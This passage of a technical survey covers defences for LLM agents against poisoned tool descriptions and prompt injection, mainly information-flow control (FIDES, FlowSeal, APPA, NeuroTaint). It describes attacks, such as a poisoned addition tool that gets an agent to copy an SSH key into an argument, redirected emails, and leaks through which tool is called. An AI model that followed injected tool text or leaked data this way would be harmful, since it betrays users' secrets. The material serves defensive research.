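System-call data helped most with attacks in a tool's own code. When a tool secretly read a credential and wrote it to a log, detectors given only the agent's messages and tool definitions averaged 0.586, while those given system calls averaged 0.976. For malicious text in retrieved documents, detectors given messages and definitions did better, averaging 0.906 against 0.703 for system calls, because such text leaves no distinctive trace in the operating system. A leak through the arguments of a remote tool probably resembles the second case, because the agent makes a connection it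 would have made anyway and sends a longer message.

Detectors using both kinds of evidence averaged a ranking score of 0.902 on poisoned tool metadata. This is encouraging, but the detectors were trained on the same type of attack, and a ranking score doesn't give the number of false alarms at a usable setting. Scores also fell by 0.08 to 0.18 when the researchers counted sessions in which the agent had loaded malicious material but never used it, so the detectors are better at recognising an attack in progress than a dangerous tool that hasn't been used yet.

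### Tests against attackers who adapt

A real attacker can download an open-source scanner and rewrite a tool description until the scanner passes it. Few of the tests allow for this, and testing a detector on attacks that are merely new to it is not a substitute.

| Defence | What the attacker could do in the test |
|---|---|
| Description scanners in *Spoofing the Toolbox* | Optimise the wording to persuade the agent and read naturally, but not to beat a particular scanner |
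| ArguShield, by Fu and Fu | Nothing, because the tools were honest |
| ToolMinimize, by Li and Xu | Use ten fixed encodings, but not prompt injection |
| System-call detectors, by King and colleagues | Use types of attack absent from training, but not react to the detector |
| Planted markers in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* | Know about the markers and monitors, but not steal credentials through tool-call arguments |

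*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (November 2026) is an exception. It tested several runtime defences against attacks that included two adaptive variants. One defence stopped every attack that had to contact an unlisted server but missed ten other variants, including both adaptive ones and those that hid the data inside authorised requests. None of the defences stopped the agent from completing all 99 steps of a harmless workload.

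Comparisons between detectors also depend on what each test counts as an attack. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that even a fully reproducible evaluation of MCP security can report an outcome partly defined by the attack's label. A detector might then get credit for recognising a planted malicious tool, whether or not any data left. Of the 2,113 cases that Shaikh and Montaruli counted as vulnerable in their tests, 64.9% showed only that the agent had called the attacker's tool, 23.0% showed contact with the attacker's server, and 12.1% showed a secret arriving.

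## Information-flow control as a defence

Under information-flow control (IFC), the host program labels data when it enters the agent, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call. A persuasive tool description may still mislead the model, but it can't change the label on a file. IFC therefore doesn't have to judge whether a description or an argument looks malicious, as a detector does, and an attacker can keep rewriting either one until it looks harmless.

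Much of the recent work on agents uses FIDES, a design from Microsoft, as a starting point or a point of comparison. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES works and what it can guarantee.

### Labels and how they combine

A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. The confidentiality part can be "public" or "secret", but a list of the people allowed to read the data is more useful.

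The labels form a lattice, which means that some are more restrictive than others and any two have a join, the least restrictive label that respects both. The join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. The join of two reader lists is their intersection, because someone who reads a text based on two documents learns something about both.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes gets the label

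{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the host won't let the agent send a reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. No attacker is involved here, so the same check also catches ordinary oversharing.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used to write a sentence, so FIDES gives each model response the join of the labels on everything the model received. This often overestimates how sensitive the response is. Its advantage over scanning is that paraphrasing, translating or encoding a secret doesn't remove the label, because the label doesn't depend on the wording.

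### The origin rule and the reader rule

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules that the host can check before a call.

The origin rule covers consequential calls, such as sending money or changing a file. The host permits such a call only if the agent chose the tool and all of its arguments in a trusted context. Once an email from a stranger is in the context, the agent can no longer make a bank transfer without approval.

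The reader rule covers calls that send data out. If S is the set of people allowed to read an argument and A is the set of people who will receive it, the host permits the call only if

A ⊆ S

The reader rule stops an attacker from making the agent send private data to anyone outside that data's reader list. It doesn't prevent prompt injection itself, so the attacker could still make the agent send public information somewhere pointless.

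The origin rule on its own lets a user release private data on purpose, for example by asking the agent to email a contract to a new client. Such a release is called declassification, and it is "robust" if untrusted content can't trigger it. The origin rule ensures this by requiring a trusted context. Enforcing both rules gives the strongest protection, but then the agent can't send the contract to the new client until someone adds the client to the contract's reader list.

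### The addition tool under these rules

In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent copied an SSH key into a spare field of a tool that adds two numbers. Suppose Alice asks an agent that uses FIDES to add 17 and 25, and the tool's description misleads the agent in the same way.

The agent opens the key file, and the host labels the contents {Alice}. The operator of the addition server will read every argument, so A contains the operator. The operator isn't in {Alice}, so the reader rule blocks any call that contains the key. The two numbers come from Alice's message, which FIDES labels trusted and public by default, so they may go to anyone.

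A simple version of the system would block the numbers as well. Once the key is in the context, everything the model writes gets the label {Alice}, including "17" and "25". The addition would fail, and so would every later call to an outside service.

FIDES avoids this by storing some tool results in variables. When a result has a more restrictive label than the context, the host puts it in separate memory and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still use that name as an argument, and the host substitutes the contents just before the call. In Alice's case, the context and the numbers stay public, but the spare field refers to a variable labelled {Alice}, so the host blocks the call. The agent receives a message about the violation and can retry with the numbers alone.

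The published algorithm includes this precise treatment of secrets, but Costa and colleagues didn't measure it. In their tests, the agent created variables only for untrusted data.

### Asking an isolated model

Variables are enough when the agent only has to move data, as when a user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague. If the user wants a summary of the emails, a model has to read them. FIDES sends them to an isolated model that has no tools, and stores the summary in a new variable with the emails' label. An injection in an email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the isolated model call a tool.

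Some tasks require the main model to learn something about the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the host stores them in a variable.
2. The agent asks the isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, and permits only a yes or a no.
3. The agent looks at the answer.
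4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another variable.
5. The agent passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The main model receives one bit. FIDES records this in the data's label, which can include a type such as yes-or-no, a fixed list of options, or free text. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a consequential tool call but block untrusted free text from doing so. Restricting the answer to one bit leaves little room for an injection to enter or for stolen data to leave.

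The answer can still be wrong, because the email's author can turn a no into a yes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer's screen, also warns that unlimited yes-or-no checks on the same hidden data could eventually reveal all of it. The adapted version therefore limits the number of steps, much as a capacity budget would. Extracting a 256-bit key would take at least 256 yes-or-no answers.

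### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four simulated workplaces. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are now far out of date.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, a basic agent carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks off, because the model could still open the variables. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any.

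That zero was measured with ideal labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive in a field wrongly marked as trusted. A company has to choose its labels without knowing the attacks in advance.

The checks also prevented legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

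| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The checks lowered the score by 42 points, and variables and the isolated model recovered 8 of them. With o1, FIDES scored 16 points higher than the basic agent with checks, because o1 was better at using variables. Some failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the origin rule forbids when the file is untrusted.

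Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair to IFC. The unprotected agent completes more tasks because nobody checks its actions, whereas real products often ask the user to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals over the benchmark. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar completion rates.

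By this measure, IFC reduces the user's work. FIDES completed 50.1% of the tasks without approval, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked. Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, which takes the rules into account when planning, reached 59.1%. All these figures assume a user who approves legitimate calls and would refuse malicious ones.

### What the guarantee lets through

The strongest property that an IFC system can aim for is non-interference. If two runs differ only in their secret data, an outsider must see exactly the same thing in both. FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which applies to one sequence of steps at a time. Let g be the combined effect of the steps that the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires that for any two states d₁ and d₂ with the same public data,

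g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data

The definition requires that the outsider would have seen no difference if the agent had taken the same steps with different secrets. It doesn't cover what the outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps.

An agent could read a confidential medical record and then call a tool on an outsider's server, choosing a news headlines tool if the patient has diabetes and an exchange rate tool if not. Neither tool takes any arguments, so the reader rule has nothing to check, but the server's operator learns the diagnosis from which tool is called. Each sequence of actions satisfies explicit secrecy, because the call it contains looks the same whatever the record contains, but the two sequences together violate non-interference, because the record determines which call the operator sees.

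The order of calls can leak data in the same way. An agent that always calls the same three tools once each can do so in six orders, so its choice of order can convey up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

Costa and colleagues accept this leak because non-interference would make most agents useless. After reading anything secret, an agent could no longer use tools whose effects outsiders can observe, so an assistant that had opened the user's inbox couldn't browse the web afterwards. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages. The origin rule reduces the risk if the host treats calls to outside servers as consequential, because injected text then can't determine which of them the agent makes.

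### When the tool description is the attack

FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trusted. Kolluri and colleagues make the same assumption and list tool poisoning as out of scope. The published guarantees therefore don't cover the attack in Invariant Labs' demonstration, even though the reader rule happens to stop it in Alice's case.

The mathematics of FIDES can handle an untrusted description. The main loop gives each model response the label

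ℓ_history ⊔ ℓ_tools

where ⊔ is the join, ℓ_history is the label of the conversation and ℓ_tools is the label of the tool definitions. The agents that Costa and colleagues built set ℓ_tools to trusted and public. A cautious host could set it to untrusted whenever a third party wrote one of the descriptions. The host would have to decide this itself, because, as Shaikh and Montaruli point out, an MCP tool description is free text with no machine-readable security metadata.

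The table shows the consequences for three calls. In the first, the addition tool's description makes the agent put Alice's key in the spare field. In the second, the description makes the agent redirect an email to the attacker, as in the shadowing experiment. The third is an ordinary email that Alice wants to send. Alice typed the text of both emails, so it has the default public label. The host treats all three calls as consequential.

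| What the host requires | Key in the spare field | Redirected email | Ordinary email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted origin | Sent / blocked | Sent / blocked | Sent / blocked |
| Authorised readers | Blocked / blocked | Sent / sent | Sent / sent |
| Either one | Sent / blocked | Sent / sent | Sent / sent |
| Both | Blocked / blocked | Sent / blocked | Sent / blocked |

*Each cell shows the outcome if the host labels the description trusted, then the outcome if it labels the description untrusted.*

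The reader rule protects the key whichever label the description has, because it depends on who would receive the key, not on why the agent included it.

A host that accepts either condition is vulnerable if it trusts the description. Kolluri and colleagues accept either condition for tools that send data, so that users can release their own files without an extra step. Microsoft's sample policy for posting a message in Teams also allows any call from a trusted context before checking the readers. If a poisoned description counts as trusted, the host would treat the theft of the key as Alice's own decision and allow it.

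Labelling the description untrusted fixes this, but under a strict origin rule it also blocks Alice's ordinary email. Because the model reads every loaded description, one unfamiliar server would make every response untrusted from the first step, even in tasks that don't involve addition. Putting the description in a variable doesn't help, since the model has to read it to use the tool. At worst, the user would again have to approve every consequential call, and the agent would lose the gains FIDES showed in Kolluri and colleagues' test.

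Other options are less demanding. Someone can review a tool's description, mark it as trusted and pin it, so that any change removes the trust, but reviewers can miss a naturally worded attack, as *Spoofing the Toolbox* found. The host can also show the model a third-party tool only when the task needs it, because the FIDES loop allows a different set of tools in each query. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind that isolates tools from one another to reduce malicious influence between them. If the tool's code is available, the host can replace the tool author's description with a generated one, as *TRUSTDESC* (2026) proposes.

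Another weakness is that FIDES labels the user's current request public by default. The reader rule would therefore not stop ContextLeak's malicious tools, which collected that request. If the developer labels the whole request {Alice} instead, the addition server can't receive the two numbers it has to add. Avoiding both problems requires deciding which parts of a request a tool needs, which ArguShield tries to do with a model.

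### A checkpoint outside the model's context

FlowSeal, a system published in September 2026, applies IFC to a different threat. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that holds one person's private records while another person tries to talk it into revealing them. The attacker uses no prompt injection. In one attack, the attacker asks the agent to contribute to a shared document, which the agent treats as teamwork rather than a request for information. In another, the attacker has the agent delete the false claims from a list about the person whose records it holds, so the remaining claims are the true ones.

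Defences based on instructions fail here because the model has to recognise the situation before it can apply the instructions. The strictest existing prompt that Shim and colleagues describe in detail requires the agent to check identities and ask for consent, yet the agent still leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items in the shared-document attack and 75.6% in the deletion attack.

FlowSeal puts the check in code that intercepts every tool call. Each record has a label identifying its owner, and the code tracks which records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write or share something, the code looks up the destination. It allows trusted destinations and blocks blacklisted ones. For unknown destinations, it sends the proposed text and the relevant records, but not the attacker's conversation, to a separate model that returns only "safe" or "blocked".

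Across eight attacks, agents using FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. They completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best baseline, which leaked 31.8% of the items in the shared-document attack. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack obtained 34.7% of the items from an agent using PrivacyChecker, an existing defence, and none from one using FlowSeal.

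Much of this depends on the separate model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that approved everything, leakage in the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. A rule that blocked everything kept leakage to 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. The formal guarantee explicitly excludes cases where the model wrongly outputs "safe", and Shim and colleagues report that the model sometimes misses a paraphrase.

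FlowSeal also makes the agent reluctant to share. In a variant where the owner would consent if asked, agents with four other defences delivered the requested items between 61.0% and 85.6% of the time, compared with 32.7% for FlowSeal. The agent with FlowSeal asked for consent less often, so some of its low leakage may come from sharing less overall, including items the owner would have wanted to share.

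Shim and colleagues assume honest tools and explicitly exclude poisoned tool metadata and prompt injection, so their results don't show how FlowSeal would handle the addition tool. FlowSeal could help there, because its interceptor works regardless of why the agent made a call. But the host would have to register the SSH key as a protected record and treat a call to that tool as a way of sharing data. The results also don't show that FlowSeal is better than FIDES, which Shim and colleagues didn't test. They write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model, but Costa and colleagues designed it so that ordinary code checks the labels.

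### Paraphrase, influence and memory

A label protects data only while the system keeps it attached. Many agents save notes between sessions, and if the software saves the text without its label, the next session starts with unlabelled data. The formal model in FIDES labels what tools write to storage, so this fault would come from a particular implementation.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, presented a tool for this problem in April. NeuroTaint examines an agent's logs after a run and looks for three kinds of flow from a source to a sensitive tool call:

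- Text that the agent copied or paraphrased. NeuroTaint compares the wording and the meaning of the source with the call's arguments.
- Text that influenced which call the agent made without appearing in it. NeuroTaint asks a model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral.
- Text that went through memory. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text, so that it can connect a financial forecast saved on one day with a report written three days later.

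The second kind includes some of the leaks that explicit secrecy permits. NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 test cases that required this analysis.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, half of them with a real flow. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real flows found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

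| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES, as modelled by Cai and colleagues | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

Cai and colleagues tested a stand-in for FIDES that raises an alarm when a log contains a known path from a source to a sensitive tool, so the table doesn't show that FIDES itself would let half of these flows through. The real FIDES runs during the task and labels everything the model writes after reading the source, so it would label a paraphrase too. The stand-in also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it didn't recognise the tools there. On the older InjecAgent benchmark, the two systems scored almost the same.

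In the stand-in's 106 false alarms, the agent read an untrusted source and then used a sensitive tool, but nothing from the source reached the call. An enforcing system that treats every such path as a flow would have blocked this legitimate work.

NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it can't prevent a leak, but it suits investigations and checks on whether a company's labels are complete. Few benchmarks are comparable to NeuroTaint's. Wang and colleagues surveyed how researchers record agents' actions and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to outcome.

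### Over-blocking and declassification

The join can only make a label more restrictive, so an agent gradually loses permissions as it reads, which is called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents, without using a language model, to find out how much a better arrangement could help. Each simulated task had up to 20 tool calls, and they counted a call as a loss if it introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some.

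Routing messages through intermediaries spread the labels further. With four sensitive calls out of 20, a team that sent every message through a central coordinator lost about 5 percentage points more calls than a team with direct links. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the loss, as did dividing the work among more agents. But the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the team's size, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for 20. No arrangement prevented the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification. Their measure is pessimistic, since a real policy wouldn't block every call made after reading something sensitive.

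Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo and removed more of the unnecessary labels than seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%. It also kept the labels on almost all attack flows, but this was measured only on known attacks. A system that drops labels based on an estimate loses the guarantee that made IFC attractive.

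Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, keep the strict labels and give the agent ways to recover from a block. They prove that reading more data can never clear a call that the reader rule has blocked. In their system, someone with the authority can approve that exact call, but the approval doesn't cover later ones. A trusted program can redact or otherwise transform the data, or work out the correct label if the data came from a tool without labels. The agent can also avoid a block by opening sensitive files in a temporary copy of the conversation, which returns only a short answer in a fixed format.

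APPA's checks also cover tools that read and send in one step. A tool that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it looks harmless if the host checks only what the agent has read so far. APPA checks the label that the call would produce, which works only if the tool's declaration is accurate. In 1,320 test runs with APPA, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks, depending on the setting.

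In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the company could declassify the account number of the supplier the analyst named, for the bank-detail checker only. The summary of thirty invoices would keep its label, so the reader rule would block it. Writing a declassification rule takes knowledge of the business, and every outside tool needs its own rule.

Asking at the right moment can also reduce the burden on the user. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email (marks it as trusted), the agent can do all ten without further questions. Otherwise the user has to approve ten separate calls. Prudentia has no similar shortcut for confidentiality and asks the user about each call, because whether to release private information depends too much on the situation.

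### Who assigns the labels

Some labels can be taken from existing metadata, such as an email's sender and recipients, a shared document's access list, or a code repository's public or private status. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This would stop the known attack in which an issue on a public repository makes the agent publish private code.

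*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that clients can't reliably get the labels that information-flow control needs through MCP, because its annotations are minimal and optional. It proposes requiring every server to declare what its tools can do, how sensitive their data is and how far to trust their output. A company can rely on such declarations from its own tools. For tools on the open market, the paper suggests certification or a restriction to trusted vendors.

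Microsoft suggests that a host could use existing MCP annotations to unconditionally allow any tool marked as read-only and limited to a closed set of data. But each server supplies its own annotations, so whoever writes a malicious addition tool could claim both properties and escape the reader rule. The MCP specification already tells clients not to rely on annotations from untrusted servers, so this shortcut is safe only for servers that the company has vetted.

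A more ordinary risk is that a developer forgets to label a tool. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's product documentation gives the default as untrusted and public and describes it as failing closed, which is true of the origin rule but not of the reader rule. Under either default, if the tool that reads files is unlabelled, an SSH key counts as public and the reader rule lets it go anywhere.

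### Adoption in products

Microsoft's Agent Framework checks each tool call against the combined label of everything in the context. An agent that has opened a private file therefore can't post any public comment, even a harmless one, until someone approves it. The approval request shows the tool and the label that caused the block. Developers can first run the system without enforcement and check the logs to see what it would have blocked, which helps them find missing labels and excessive restrictions before users encounter them.

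GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has experimental support for IFC that users have to switch on. It updates the context's label when a tool returns a result and enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server. For other servers, Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels and policies. Someone has to specify the format of each tool's output, write a function that works out its labels, and write or choose a policy.

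Microsoft plans to propose a standard way to include labels and policies in MCP. For now, Copilot CLI's built-in support doesn't extend to third-party servers, which are the most likely source of a poisoned tool description.
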